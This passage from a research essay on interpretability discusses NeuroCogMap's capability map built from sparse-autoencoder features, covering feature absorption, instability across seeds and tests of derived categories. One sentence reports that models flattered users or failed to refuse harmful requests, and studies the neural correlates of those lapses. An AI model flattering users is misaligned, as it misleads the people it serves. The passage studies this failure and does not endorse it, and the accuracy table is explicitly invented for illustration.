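Grouping the activity first still relies on human categories, because someone has to choose the texts. The objection that deriving categories from brain data is circular therefore applies here too.

Human categories also affect the links between parcels and capabilities. Half of each NeuroCogMap link score is the similarity between two pieces of text, so a parcel that GPT-OSS-20B named "Fact-Check" gets a stronger link to verification partly because of its name. Researchers could avoid this by calculating the links from activity and interventions alone, then checking whether the names agree with those links.

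### When the features themselves change

A map built from features also depends on the autoencoder. When researchers train a larger one, a general feature often splits into several specific ones. Feature absorption also changes what features mean, because a general feature misses some cases that a more specific feature covers. In an example from *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025), every text about India is also about Asia, so the autoencoder may learn one feature for India and another for "Asia except India".

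*A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that the sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose "Asia" and "India" are perpendicular directions of length 1, and a text about India contains both at strength 1. Without absorption, two features fire and the penalty is proportional to 2. Now move a share $\delta$ of the Asia direction into the India feature. The Asia feature needs to fire at a strength of only $1-\delta$, and the India feature's direction grows to length $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, so the penalty becomes

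$$1 - \delta + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$$

With full absorption ($\delta = 1$), this is 1.41, which is 29% less, and the reconstruction is just as good. Researchers can detect absorption by training a probe for the general concept and finding cases where the probe succeeds but the concept's main feature does not activate. They then check whether another feature supplies the missing direction.

NeuroCogMap groups features that respond to the same sentences, so absorption can affect its groupings. The "India" and "Asia except India" features would rarely fire together, so the method could put them in different parcels unless both tend to fire alongside the same other features. A reader might then conclude that the model uses different functions for the two subjects, when the difference came from the autoencoder.

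Even retraining the same autoencoder can change its features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) varied only the random seed, which sets the initial weights. In autoencoders with 131,000 features, trained on activations from one part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. They recommend treating features as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as a complete list of what the model uses.

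### What stays constant

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found more agreement in GPT-2. They trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on the same layer. They counted a feature as reappearing in another autoencoder if that autoencoder had a direction whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other autoencoders. Many features reappeared in nearly all of them, and a smaller group in almost none. The 75% isn't directly comparable to the 30% in Paulo and Belrose's example, because the model and the number of features differ.

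Removing the stable features harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable features respond more often to surface details. The word "substring" appeared in the automatic descriptions of 38.9% of unstable features and 11.3% of stable ones.

As a group, though, the unstable features occupy much the same part of the activation space in every autoencoder, even though their individual directions differ, so they aren't just noise. Similarly, you can describe the location of a house as 3 km east and 4 km north of you, or as 5 km away along a straight road. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that autoencoders often choose different directions within a shared region, and they reproduced this with artificial data.

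A list of functions should therefore be more reliable if it rests on stable features or shared regions. Sun and colleagues checked their parcels under 16 combinations of clustering settings, but every combination started from the same trained autoencoders. Their 3% rule may help, since stable features fire more often than unstable ones in GPT-2. A direct test would be to rebuild the map from autoencoders with other seeds and sizes, and measure how often two sentences that activate the same parcel in one map also share a parcel in another. Gerasimov and colleagues also built new autoencoders from the features that recurred most often across seeds. These reconstructed the activations almost as well as ordinary autoencoders, so they would make a good starting point.

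### Showing that a derived category is better

A stable category could still be less useful than the one it is meant to replace. Researchers can compare the two on tasks that weren't used to build the map. One NeuroCogMap parcel is called "Contradiction Analysis", and its description mentions words such as "not". If it detects contradictions, it should respond to "The shop was shut all day. Ben bought milk there at noon", but not to a consistent sentence that contains "not". Researchers should write down such predictions before recording activity, then compare the parcel's likelihood ratio with that of units selected for an inherited category such as logical reasoning.

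Derived categories should also predict failures that inherited ones miss. Sun and colleagues found some evidence of this. When the models flattered users or failed to refuse harmful requests, activity changed more in parcels related to controlling behaviour than in parcels related to knowledge. The same comparison for the 45 capabilities showed a difference in the same direction, but it was not significant. However, there are six times as many parcels, which makes a difference easier to detect, and each capability's activity is a weighted mixture of parcels, which blurs any difference. A fairer comparison would use equal numbers of derived and inherited categories, each with its own units.

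The team also used the parcels to predict brain activity in people listening to stories. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.407 with the recorded activity, compared with 0.367 for the best alternative from the same model. But the parcels combine features from 26 layers, which could improve predictions however the features are grouped. Testing randomly grouped features would show how much the grouping adds.

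Ablation is the clearest test when the two lists disagree about which tasks belong together. Sun and colleagues point out that a task that requires memory in people may only require a model to look something up in its prompt. Suppose a derived list replaces "memory" with "recall", for facts learned in training, and "lookup", for facts in the prompt. The table gives invented results for removing the lookup units.

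| | Name a capital city | Find a name in the prompt | Find a variable's value in code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited category | Memory | Memory | Programming |
| Derived category | Recall | Lookup | Lookup |
| Drop in accuracy (percentage points) | 1 | 30 | 28 |

These results would favour the derived list, because removing the units harms one memory task and the programming task but spares the other memory task. If removing them had harmed both memory tasks and spared the programming task, the results would have favoured the inherited category. To support the new category, the result should also hold for units chosen with a different autoencoder, and for prompts and programs unlike those used to find the units.
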